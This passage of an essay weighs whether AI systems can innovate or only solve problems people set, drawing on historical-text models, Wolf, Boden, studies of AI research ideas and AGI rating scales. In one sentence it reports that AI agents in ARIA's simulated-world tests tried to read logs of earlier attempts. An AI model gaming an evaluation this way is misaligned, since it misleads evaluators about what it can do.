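These failures are weak evidence about modern AI, because models trained on old texts are far less capable. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Their collection of scientific papers made up only 0.13% of this text, although some of the books also cover science. Their model correctly answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions, compared with 77.4% for a modern model a little over half its size.

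In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. After seeing examples of Python code, it could write correct programs only if they were one line long or small changes to the examples. Both models' training texts are also mainly in English. Einstein published in German, and much of the geometry he needed was in German, French or Italian, so even a model that reasoned brilliantly might not have had the material it needed.

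Success would also be hard to trust. Levine and colleagues found that their model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, so later facts had leaked into its training data. A model that produced general relativity might likewise have learned it from a modern footnote.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they can gather well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the models now proving theorems. There may not be enough text from before 1911 to run Hassabis's test with today's training methods.

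Simulated worlds are one way around the shortage. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model several simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. This result supports Zahavy, but the model was specialised, and a general reasoning model can propose a formula and test it.

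ARIA (2026), a British research agency, tests general models in a similar way by having AI agents work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead. Even when agents can't read those logs, the test measures only how well an AI finds laws once somebody has told it to look for them.

### Wolf's case that asking differs from answering

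Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar argument in March 2025, before AlphaEvolve or any olympiad gold. In *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls getting top marks throughout his education but then being a mediocre researcher, because he found it very hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building the same kind of student. In his view, a real breakthrough begins when somebody asks whether everyone is wrong, as Copernicus did about the sun and the earth. Fortune (2025) reports that he said inventing a game like Go is harder than mastering it.

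Wolf predicted that AI would soon write a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said in advance that this wouldn't count as innovation, so he can't fairly be accused of changing his standard afterwards. In mathematics, he would count connecting unrelated fields to propose a new area of research.

Still, later results have weakened some of his case. He wrote that LLMs hadn't created any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but the unit distance disproof connected infinite towers of number systems with points in a plane. He also wanted AI to challenge what its training data contains. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, and many expected the matrix multiplication exponent to be 2, and AI systems proved them wrong both times. At least for the unit distance problem, this took less boldness than Copernicus needed, because the task was to prove or disprove the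 conjecture, and the model didn't have to suspect on its own that the experts were mistaken.

Wolf's standard is also extremely high. He thinks paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year in all of science and usually win Nobel Prizes. That standard is reasonable for defining an Einstein, his subject, but hardly any working scientists would count as innovators under it.

Cheap computation makes the choice of problem less important. A mathematician has to choose well because a hard problem can take years. OpenAI could try its model on every problem on a long list, so nobody had to guess which ones it could solve. But this worked only because people had already written down thousands of good questions, and AI is quickly using up the famous ones. If that continues, asking new questions will matter more.

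### Boden on exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which offer a more precise way to describe what might be missing. A person can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, explore what is possible within an accepted set of rules, or transform the rules so that new ideas become possible. She called such a set of rules a conceptual space. For example, mathematicians explored Euclid's geometry for two thousand years, then transformed it in the 19th century by dropping his rule about parallel lines.

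AlphaEvolve explores spaces its users define. An AI that could only do this might one day exhaust every space people had defined and be unable to define a new one.

The unit distance disproof is harder to classify. Earlier constructions kept the number system fixed, and the model dropped that restriction, which looks like changing a rule. But number theorists already knew the richer systems well, so one could also call the disproof a combination of two fields, or the exploration of a larger space. According to 张, Mullainathan considers it a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions and didn't just search by brute force. He adds that it still combined ideas from the literature, which he distinguishes from Einstein's kind of discovery.

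This classification is hard to apply because it depends on how broadly one defines the space. General relativity transformed Newton's physics, but it also used curved geometry that Riemann had introduced in the 1850s. If an AI's use of old number theory counts against it, then perhaps Einstein's use of old geometry should count against him too. One answer is that Einstein changed what physicists took space and time to be, whereas the disproof didn't require anyone to change their view of what a point or a distance is. This seems right, and it suggests a difference of degree.

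In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), Boden observed that most professional scientists make a respectable living from exploration, which she didn't regard as second-rate. She also wrote that a program would vindicate creativity in AI if its ideas at first perplexed or repelled people and it then persuaded them that the ideas were valuable.

The new code in the Unique Games proof goes about halfway towards this. Moshkovitz found it bizarre, but a proof checker can confirm only that it works, not that it is worth studying.

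### The case for counting solved problems

The simplest argument for counting solutions to set problems as innovation is that neither reported wording of level 4 mentions who sets the problem. One can reply that a one-line definition leaves a lot out, and that people often call someone an innovator for seeing an opportunity that others missed. The second point applies better to business than to mathematics, where some of the greatest honours go to people who solve old problems.

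People get credit for solving problems that others set. Andrew Wiles is famous for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which Fermat had stated more than 350 years earlier. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he describes as a 50-year-old challenge. Less celebrated researchers also get many of their problems from supervisors, funders or earlier papers. If a doctoral student fully solved 234 of the 4,000 open problems on a supervisor's list, no examiner would object that the supervisor had written the list.

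The best reply is that people who work on someone else's problem still ask many questions of their own. Wiles decided to spend years on a theorem that most mathematicians thought was out of reach, and he chose which intermediate results to aim for and which approaches to abandon. An AI that only filled in steps for him would not have been an innovator.

But this reply favours the newer AI systems more than it counts against them. The unit distance model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning from a single prompt, so it must have set its own intermediate goals. AlphaEvolve did much less of this, since each LLM call produced one edit and people usually supplied the most helpful reformulations.

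The methods in some AI proofs are another reason to count them as innovation, since experts had worked on the unit distance and Unique Games problems for a long time without finding these approaches. An approach that surprises experts may still come from a paper they haven't read. The mathematicians who studied the unit distance disproof found no such paper, but probably nobody has checked most of OpenAI's October manuscripts that carefully.

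### Whether AI can find good questions

The most direct evidence on this question comes from a 2024 study by Si and others and its follow-up. In the first study, reviewers rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than those of experts. More than 100 researchers in language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them blind. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

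For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the finished projects blind. The scores for AI ideas fell much further, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists:

| Change in score after execution | AI ideas | Human ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
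| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas at first scored higher on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83, but later scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although the later difference was not statistically significant. This is probably because reviewers have to guess whether a proposal will work, and the AI proposals sounded better than they were. The ideas came from models that are now two years old, and people chose the topics, so the study is better evidence about how to evaluate research ideas than about what current models can propose.

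Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tested methods that generated astronomy questions from papers published up to the end of 2020. Mao froze the questions and compared them with papers from 2021 to 2026 to see whether anyone had answered them or refuted an assumption behind them. One question challenged a claim that the planet HD 209458b has very little water, and three later analyses refuted the claim.

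Later papers engaged with 96% of the questions that an LLM wrote when simply prompted, compared with 73% of those from randomly filled templates. But they answered only 15% of the LLM's questions, hardly more than the 11% for the templates, and refuted none of its assumptions. A method that first picked questions from the structure of the published evidence did much better: later papers answered 39% of its questions and refuted 13% of its assumptions. The LLM seems to have chosen topics that astronomers like to discuss, without being able to predict which questions were about to be settled. It was trained on many of the later papers, which should have helped.

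The labels are unreliable, however. Two people who sorted the same outcomes agreed only slightly more than chance, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measure is also biased towards questions that astronomers can settle quickly. A question as deep as the Riemann hypothesis would have counted as unanswered for 167 years. Mao has frozen another 200 questions to score against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no current model can have seen.

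*InquiTree* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks taken from research papers, gives another reason for caution, because all but one of the models did worse on papers published after their training data ended. The test used only 30 papers, though, so the later ones may just have been harder.

Computers have been posing mathematical questions for much longer. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti, which proposed inequalities between properties of graphs and discarded any that a graph in its collection violated. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points of a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. In a triangle, for example, both numbers are 1. The mathematician Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

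So a simple program can generate a question that a good mathematician finds worth answering. But Graffiti, too, was exploring a space that a person had defined, because Fajtlowicz chose the properties it compared.

Choosing questions may be hard for AI partly because the choices are hard to score. Lean can check a proof immediately, but the value of a question can take decades to become clear. Govindan Rangarajan, director of the Indian Institute of Science, said that training on many people's preferences tends to average out their tastes, and suggested having an LLM learn from one master scientist, as an apprentice would. Hassabis thought that machines would have to develop taste by doing experiments themselves. Neither idea is evidence that machines can't learn taste.

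### Rating performance, generality and autonomy separately

Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, set out by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues in *Levels of AGI*, avoids much of this dispute by separating performance, generality and autonomy. Performance compares a system with skilled adults. A competent system is at least as good as half of them, an expert system as good as 90% and a virtuoso as good as 99%, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Generality is whether the system performs at that level on a narrow set of tasks or a wide range, including learning new skills. Autonomy depends on how people use the system, and ranges from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent.

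AlphaEvolve set records for 14 matrix sizes in 2025, so it was arguably superhuman at the narrow task of finding small matrix multiplication methods. It had about as much autonomy as a consultant, doing substantial work but only when a person called on it.

The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was general-purpose, but OpenAI has published too little about it to grade its performance across a wide range of tasks. In mathematics, it probably performed at the virtuoso level or higher. Its autonomy was closest to the expert level, at which the AI leads the work while people give guidance or do smaller jobs, such as tidying up the proof.

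Neither case is out of order on this scheme, because a system can perform very well with little autonomy. But the scheme has no grade for originality, so it doesn't answer the question that Wolf and Hassabis care about. Percentiles are also hard to apply to discoveries. A system that solves a problem everyone else has failed to solve has outperformed all people on that problem, but this doesn't establish how it compares with them on other problems.

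### What OpenAI has forecast and claimed

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* followed the order of the scale. He wrote that 2025 had brought agents that could do real cognitive work, and that 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve's new constructions a month earlier, so he presumably meant something deeper or didn't count them.

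In November 2025, OpenAI was more specific in *AI progress and recommendations*. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026, and was "pretty confident" that it would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. This forecast was much too cautious. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture about six months later, and the far larger results of autumn 2026 came more than a year before 2028. Neither forecast covers who would choose the problems.

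OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it has reached level 4, and it has become vaguer about AGI. When reporters asked Brockman in September 2026 whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had any effect under a contract. Siegler reports that he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". An earlier agreement with Microsoft had given the term legal consequences, and without them OpenAI has less need to define it.

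*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the benchmark organisation ARC Prize, sees invention as the main remaining gap. Knoop thinks GPT-6 Astra can make sense of an unfamiliar environment and pursue goals within it, but that there isn't yet evidence that it can invent new concepts or research programmes. ARC Prize plans to focus its next test, ARC-AGI-4, on invention.
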